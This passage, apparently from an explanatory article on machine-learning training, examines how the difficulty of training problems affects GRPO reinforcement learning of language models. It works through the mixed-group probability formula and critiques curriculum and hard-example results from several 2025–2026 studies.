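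The puzzles' human ratings rose only slightly with transitional level, from an average of 1525 at the lowest level to 1646 at the highest, although the simulated players ranged from 1100 to 1900. In mathematics, problems at higher transitional levels were longer and had more steps on average. Human labels therefore contain some of the same information as transitional levels, but the curricula based on human labels did worse.

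### What reinforcement learning can learn from

The choice of problems matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

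and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

For a model with success rate p on a problem, the chance that a group of n answers contains both right and wrong ones is

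1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Mixed group with 8 answers | Mixed group with 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

A problem is therefore wasted when it is far too easy or far too hard for the model being trained. Human labels can't identify these problems because they are the same for every model. Larger groups of sampled answers help at both extremes but require more compute. *Knapsack RL* gives more samples to the problems that benefit most from them, which raised the share of useful gradients by up to 40% and mathematics scores by 2 to 4 points on average.

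Experiments by Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, show how badly training can fail without problems the model can sometimes solve. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with GRPO on Blocksworld puzzles, sorted by the number of moves in the plan. Before training, the model solved 4% of the trivial puzzles and none of the others. Accuracy after training depended on which levels they included:

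| Levels in training | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium and hard | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy, medium and hard | 0% | 55.5% | 15.5% | 0% |
| All four | 98% | 100% | 83.3% | 21.1% |

At a success rate of 4%, a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures about 28% of the time, so the model could start learning from the trivial puzzles. Here a label based only on plan length was enough to identify them.

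The evidence that order matters is weaker. Parashar and colleagues also tested schedules that shift gradually from easy to hard. With K levels numbered from 0 to K − 1, the chance of drawing a problem from level k at step t of T is proportional to

exp(−(x − k)² / (2σ²)), where x = (t/T)^β × (K − 1)

The value of x is the level in focus, and σ sets how far the sampling spreads to other levels. With four levels, a β of 0.5 and a σ of 0.5, x is 1.5 a quarter of the way through training, so easy and medium problems each make up about 49% of the sample. With a β of 0.25, the focus reaches the same point after only 6% of training. These are the results on the hard level:

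| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown (reach a target number) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels equally | 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| Strictly easy to hard | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Gradual, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Gradual, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gradual, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

The main comparison uses the best of the three gradual settings for each task, which makes the method look more dependable than it is. Only the fastest shift beat equal sampling on all three tasks, and its gain on Countdown was under one point. The Blocksworld percentages are consistent with a test of about 150 puzzles, which would give a standard error of nearly four points, and the equal-sampling result is 26.3% in one table and 21.1% in others. A strict easy-to-hard order was much worse than equal sampling on Blocksworld, probably because the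 model forgot or overlearned the early puzzles.

The same reasoning explains why Mordig and colleagues saw no benefit from ordering the training data. Their models could already solve some problems at most of the training levels, so random sampling produced mixed groups from the start.

### Are the hardest examples the best?

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, report that a model learns most from the problems it fails most often. They sampled five answers to each GSM8K training problem from the untrained model, ranked the problems by success rate, and used GRPO with groups of eight to train on different tenths of the data. Accuracy rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

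| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

The result fits the formula for mixed groups. For Qwen3 4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest tenth of problems had a mixed group, compared with 3.7% on the easiest tenth. The lower figure is about what the formula predicts for a success rate of 99.5%. The weaker Llama model still had mixed groups on 21% of steps with its easiest problems, and the choice of problems made little difference for that model.

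"Hardest" means the hardest tenth of a test for schoolchildren. If the models had been unable to solve these problems, every answer in every group would have been wrong and the models would have learned nothing. The hardest problems worked best because most of the alternatives were too easy. Their advantage over a random tenth (1 to 5 points) is much smaller than their advantage over the easiest tenth.

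Much of the initial failure may have had little to do with mathematics. Qwen3 4B had a success rate below 25% on 409 of 1,000 GSM8K problems, whereas Qwen2.5 1.5B, an older and much smaller model, solved 68% of GSM8K before training in Parashar and colleagues' tests. Perhaps Qwen3 4B often formatted its answers in a way the grading program couldn't read, or reached its output limit before finishing. Training on the "hard" problems would then partly teach the model how to present its answers, which could explain gains of over 30 points from 1,000 training steps.

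Pikus and colleagues also found that only the model trained on the hardest tenth improved on the 2025 AIME, from 33% to 40%. That test had 15 questions, so the gain amounts to one more correct answer.

The advice reverses for weaker models and harder problems. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), Yadav, Yadav and Goyal trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. Training with GRPO on only the easier problems matched the accuracy of training on all of them at every difficulty level, in about 45% of the training steps. The small models rarely found a correct answer to the hard problems, so those problems added mostly noise. In one case, Parashar and colleagues found that training Llama 3.2 3B on only the hard MATH problems lowered its accuracy at that difficulty level from 24.1% to 7.5%.

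It is better to choose problems that the model sometimes solves than to choose "hard" or "easy" ones. The exact success rate matters little, since a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures about 90% of the time or more when the rate is anywhere between 25% and 75%. Such a mixed group ensures that the model learns something, but what it learns may not help on the problems that matter. Parashar and colleagues tested Self-Evolve, which aims for problems with a 50% success rate. It beat equal sampling on hard MATH problems (48.6% against 46.3%) but did worse on hard Blocksworld puzzles (13.8% against 21.1%).

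### How human labels go out of date

Human difficulty labels are most useful at the start of training, before anyone has run the model on the problems. They work best when they cover a wide range of difficulty within one kind of task, as plan length does in Blocksworld. Developers can then use them to find problems easy enough for a weak model to get its first rewards. In a test that mixes subjects, where grade levels and expert ratings barely correlate with model difficulty, a random sample is probably as good as one chosen by label.

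The results from Mordig and colleagues show how quickly the useful level can change. The table gives the success rate of Llama 3.2 1B on arithmetic problems before and after GRPO on problems with one to five steps, along with the chance of a mixed group of eight at those rates:

| Steps | Success before | Success after | Mixed groups before | Mixed groups after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 34% | 15% |
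| 3 | 62% | 98% | 98% | 15% |
| 5 | 39% | 90% | 98% | 57% |
| 8 | 18% | 71% | 80% | 94% |
| 11 or more | 3% | 27% | 22% | 92% |

The calculation treats all problems with the same number of steps as equally hard, so the real chances would be somewhat lower. Problems with more steps were still harder after training, so the label's ranking remained correct. But three-step problems had gone from nearly always useful to mostly wasted, while the longest problems had become some of the best to train on.

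Human difficulty labels don't change as a model trains, so they can't show which problems it has since mastered. This is a problem for Lugoloobi and Russell's suggestion that the labels suit curriculum design because probes that predict them stayed accurate during training.

Tracking the model's progress takes little extra compute in GRPO, because the method already samples several answers to each problem. A developer can start with groups based on human labels, record the success rate in each group during training, and shift the sampling toward groups with mixed results. The developer also needs to retest problems the model hasn't seen for a while, since training on other problems may have raised or lowered its success rate on them. For tasks that take an agent hours, sampling eight attempts at each takes a lot of compute, so it may be worth relying on human completion time for longer.
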